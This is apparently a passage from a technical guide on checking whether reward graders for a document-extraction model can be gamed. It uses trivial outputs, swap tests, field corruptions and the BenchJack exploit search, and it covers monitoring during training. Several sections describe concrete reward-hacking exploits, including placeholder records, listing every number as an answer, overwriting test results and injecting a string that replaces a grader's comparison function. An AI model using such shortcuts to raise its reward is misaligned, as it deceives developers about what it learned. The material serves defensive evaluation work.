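Both examples come from deliberate audits, and neither audit trained a model on these scores.

Zhu and colleagues also helped repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. For one type of attack, its grader counted the attack as successful if a `SLEEP` command appeared in the database log, even if the database had never run it. This mistake inflated the agents' success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

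### Trivial outputs

The easiest test is to grade outputs that a program can make without extracting anything. Their score is the trivial baseline. The table applies this test to four graders from earlier sections, using the Harlow Paper invoice. The flawed extraction has six correct fields, a misread invoice number, and the text "£492.00" as its total.

| Output | Schema-only | 0.3/0.7 sum | Label-free checks | Points (*k* = 1) |
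|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty object `{}` | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| All null | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Placeholders | 1 | 0.475 | 0.25 | −3 |
| Copied input | 1 | 0.475 | 0.25 | −4 |
| Flawed extraction | 0 | 0.525 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The placeholder record shows that the schema-only grader rewards output with no content. A developer who tried only `{}` and the all-null record would conclude that the grader works, because both break the schema. The label-free grader has a different fault, which is that it scores placeholders above the flawed extraction because it gives every invalid record zero. The developer could fix this by scoring the fields that are still readable.

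When a grader scores extraction, every trivial output should score well below the untrained model's average. Otherwise, the model could raise its reward by returning a trivial output instead of extracting data. Wang and colleagues recommend a stricter test, which runs an agent that returns empty responses on every task and treats any score above zero as a flaw. That test is too strict for extraction because `null` is sometimes correct, and an all-null record can score 80 percent on a form whose fields are mostly absent from the document.

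The developer should also test the best fixed record, which contains the most common reference value for each field. Suppose 90 percent of invoices are in sterling, 80 percent have no purchase order, and values in the other six fields almost never repeat. Returning GBP, `null` and six arbitrary values for every invoice then gets (0.9 + 0.8) / 8, or about 21 percent, of fields right. A model that scores 25 percent is only about 4 percentage points better than this fixed record.

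If the grader includes a model judge, the list should also contain a single space and a colon, which fooled several judges in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

### Swapped outputs

A swap test grades each output against the wrong input. If the score doesn't fall, the grader isn't using the input or the reference values.

```python
def swap_test(grade, outputs, rows):
    shifted = rows[1:] + rows[:1]
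    own = [grade(o, r) for o, r in zip(outputs, rows)]
    swapped = [grade(o, r) for o, r in zip(outputs, shifted)]
    return sum(own) / len(own), sum(swapped) / len(swapped)
```

The outputs should be correct records if the developer has them, but the untrained model's own records also work. The developer should shuffle the rows first, because neighbouring invoices in a file often come from the same supplier.

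Even a good grader will score swapped records above zero, because some values match by chance. If 90 percent of invoices are in pounds and the rest in euros, two random invoices share a currency 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If 80 percent have no purchase order, both lack one 64 percent of the time. If values never repeat in the other six fields, the expected share of matching fields is (0.82 + 0.64) / 8, or about 18 percent.

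A grader passes if scores for correct records fall from near full marks to about that level. They stay at 1.0 under the schema-only grader and fall to about 0.43 under the 0.3/0.7 sum, with 0.30 of that coming from the schema.

The swap test scores each record against a different invoice. Because its records look real, it would expose a grader that accepts placeholders such as Acme Corp even if nobody had thought to list them as trivial outputs to test. But it can't detect a reward for copying, because a copied invoice also scores lower against a different invoice. It can also miss a grader that checks only two or three fields, since those are enough to make the score fall.

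### Single-field corruptions

To find unchecked fields, a developer can take a correct record, change one value at a time and grade the result. These are some results for the label-free grader:

| Field | Change | Score | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| vendor | Harlow Paper Ltd to Acme Corp | 0.875 | Yes |
| vendor | Harlow Paper Ltd to Subtotal | 1 | No |
| invoice_number | 4471 to 4417 | 0.875 | Yes |
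| invoice_number | 4471 to 2026 | 1 | No |
| invoice_date | 2026-03-03 to 2026-03-04 | 0.875 | Yes |
| total | 492 to 429 | 0.625 | Yes |
| currency | GBP to EUR | 0.875 | Yes |
| purchase_order | `null` to 4471 | 1 | No |

The grader detects invented values but not values copied from elsewhere on the invoice. The test therefore needs to corrupt each field in several ways, including with a blank, a default, a slightly wrong value, a value from another invoice and a value from elsewhere on the same invoice.

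The test also needs more than one document. The label-free grader has a date bug that can't show up on the Harlow Paper invoice. On an invoice dated 13 March 2026, it also accepts 3 March, because the text "13 March 2026" contains "3 March 2026". Testing a near-miss corruption of the date on that invoice would expose the bug.

A grader passes if every corruption lowers the score and harmless changes, such as "Limited" for "Ltd", don't. A model judge can give different scores to the same record, so the drop has to exceed that variation. Twenty invoices with eight fields each and five corruptions per field produce 800 test records. A code grader can score them in seconds, while a model judge that scores only the changed field needs 800 calls.

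Some grader failures appear only when a test changes two values at once. The label-free grader detects a wrong subtotal or a wrong tax on its own, but not a swap of the two amounts. ThinkJSON's rounded reward detects one wrong field but not a second.

### Using a strong model to search for shortcuts

A test that takes more resources is to ask a capable model to find outputs that score well without doing the task. Wang and colleagues automated this for agent benchmarks with a system called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent, Claude Code in their experiments, to work out how a benchmark computes its scores, scan the code for eight kinds of flaw, and write and run an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to the model under test and may not alter the evaluator before the run begins.

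BenchJack, applied to ten popular benchmarks, found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. Many exploits relied on the agent and the grader sharing a computer, which let the agent overwrite test results, something an extraction model that only returns text can't do.

Other exploits needed only a submitted answer. On many tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, the grader searches the reply for the right answer, so one reply listing every number from 0 to 999 along with "yes", "no" and "n/a" could pass many of them. AgentBench's database tasks require a list of strings, but the grader didn't enforce that type and could run a plain string as Python code. Such a string could replace the grader's comparison function, and BenchJack passed all 300 database tasks this way. Enforcing the declared schema would have blocked this exploit,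 so a structural check can help protect a value check.

For the invoice task, the developer could give a strong model the grader's code, the schema and 20 invoices without their reference values. The model would write a program that fills in records by a simple rule, then test and revise it up to 50 times. The developer would then run the best program on 200 new invoices. The grader passes if that program scores no higher than the untrained extractor.

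The label-free grader would probably fail this test, because a program could satisfy the grader by returning any word of three letters or more as the vendor, any number as the invoice number and any three amounts that add up. Adding a judge would block many of those records, and the developer could then repeat the search.

### Measures to watch during training

Training can still go wrong with a grader that passes these tests, so the developer also needs to watch the model's outputs. A simple method is to run the model on the same 200 documents at regular intervals and compare its outputs with those from before training.

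| Measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blank rate per field | Rises where documents state a value | Placeholders |
| Distinct values per field | Falls | Constants or defaults |
| Share of the commonest value | Rises above its share in real data | Defaults or a repeated invention |
| Share of values found in the input | Falls | Plausible filler |
| Longest passage copied into a field | Grows | Copied input |
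| Output length | Changes sharply | Blanks if shorter, padding or copying if longer |
| Accuracy on hand-labelled documents | Stays flat or falls while reward rises | Any shortcut |

These measures can reveal drift long before the reward does. In the idealised calculation earlier, placeholder records would grow from 5 percent of the output to about 10.5 percent after ten updates, while the average reward would rise only from 0.924 to 0.928. In a sample of 200 records, the number of placeholders would go from about 10 to 21, which is noticeable, but the change in reward would be too small to distinguish from chance.

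Most of the measures can also change for good reasons. The number of distinct vendors falls if a model learns to write "Ltd" consistently, and the blank rate rises if it stops inventing purchase order numbers. A warning sign is therefore a reason to read some records before concluding that there is a problem.

The hand-labelled sample gives the clearest evidence. Its labels must not be used to compute the reward, and a person or a stricter program should mark the outputs. If the developer reuses the training grader's `matches` function, any weakness in that function will inflate both the reward and the score on the sample.

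The main sign of trouble is that reward rises but accuracy on this sample doesn't. Flat accuracy may only mean that the model is learning the format, but falling accuracy is a reason to stop the run. A sample of 100 labelled invoices has a margin of error of about 3 to 8 percentage points, wider than that of the 500 in the experiment proposed earlier, so it can reveal a collapse but could miss a slow decline.

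OpenAI's advice to compare a model grader's scores with expert judgement serves the same purpose. OpenAI also suggests collecting answers ranked by experts and checking, before training, that the grader ranks them in the same order. For the invoice, the grader should score the correct record above one with a misread digit, and score that one above the Acme Corp record.

### What hosted services let a customer see

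OpenAI's service has two calls for testing a grader before training, one that validates the grader's definition and one that runs it on a sample output. Validation returns the definition but no score, so it can't show whether the grader measures anything. One of the short examples in OpenAI's guide is a grader that returns 1.0 for every output.

The test run is more useful. According to OpenAI's *Alpha*, the reference page for these calls, it returns the reward, any sub-rewards, the running time and a set of error flags. The flags distinguish an answer that earned zero from a crash in the grader's code. The sub-rewards help only if the developer builds the grader from separate parts, because a single Python function returns only the total. With one grader for the schema and another for the values, a record that scores 0.475 overall would show full marks for structure and 0.25 for content.

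A code grader is an ordinary function, so a developer can run all the trivial, swap and corruption tests on a laptop. A few are also worth running in the hosted environment, where a missing package can silently turn off a date check.

If the service provides checkpoints during training (copies of the model from different stages), the customer can run each one on the labelled documents and keep the most accurate, which may not be the one with the highest reward. If the service shows only the reward curve, the customer can't tell better extraction from a shortcut until the job ends.

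OpenAI had planned to make grader exploitation easier to detect during training, but it is now retiring graders along with the services that use them. It has scheduled a shutdown on 30 November 2026 for Evals, the platform customers used to test models and graders, and directs customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test

There is good evidence that these tests catch only shortcuts that someone has already imagined. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch all ten benchmarks, and the original exploits then almost always failed. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new exploits, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

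Some of the new exploits were small variations on the old ones. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, includes some impossible tasks where the right response is to declare failure, so an agent could pass those by giving up immediately. The patch required it to take several other actions first, so the new exploit waited a few times and then gave up, passing 29 of the 369 tasks. In SkillsBench, which tests coding skills, a patch deleted fake testing tools if their files were small. The next exploit padded the files with comments and passed 79 of 88 tasks, as many as before. A developer who bans placeholders one at a time could likewise find that a slightly different placeholder still passes.

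On four benchmarks with a sound basic design and better separation between agent and grader, three rounds of searching for exploits and patching them cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100 percent to under 10 percent. BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks in two of them, OSWorld and WebArena, though a different model or a longer search might still find exploits.

The objection is strongest against the list of trivial outputs and weaker against the other tests. A swap test checks whether the score depends on the input, and a corruption test checks whether it depends on each field, so you can run either without knowing which shortcut to look for. Both can still miss a shortcut. Shopify's tag filter took the word "enabled" from the merchant's request, so a swap test would probably not have caught it. A corruption test would have caught it only if the corruptions had included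 changing a status filter to a tag filter.

Accuracy on a labelled sample would have fallen as the tag filters spread, even if nobody knew about the trick. So a developer shouldn't train without such a sample, even if the grader does well in tests beforehand. The sample has to resemble the training data. If it contains only clean, typed invoices, a model could learn to leave fields blank on faint scans without lowering its measured accuracy.
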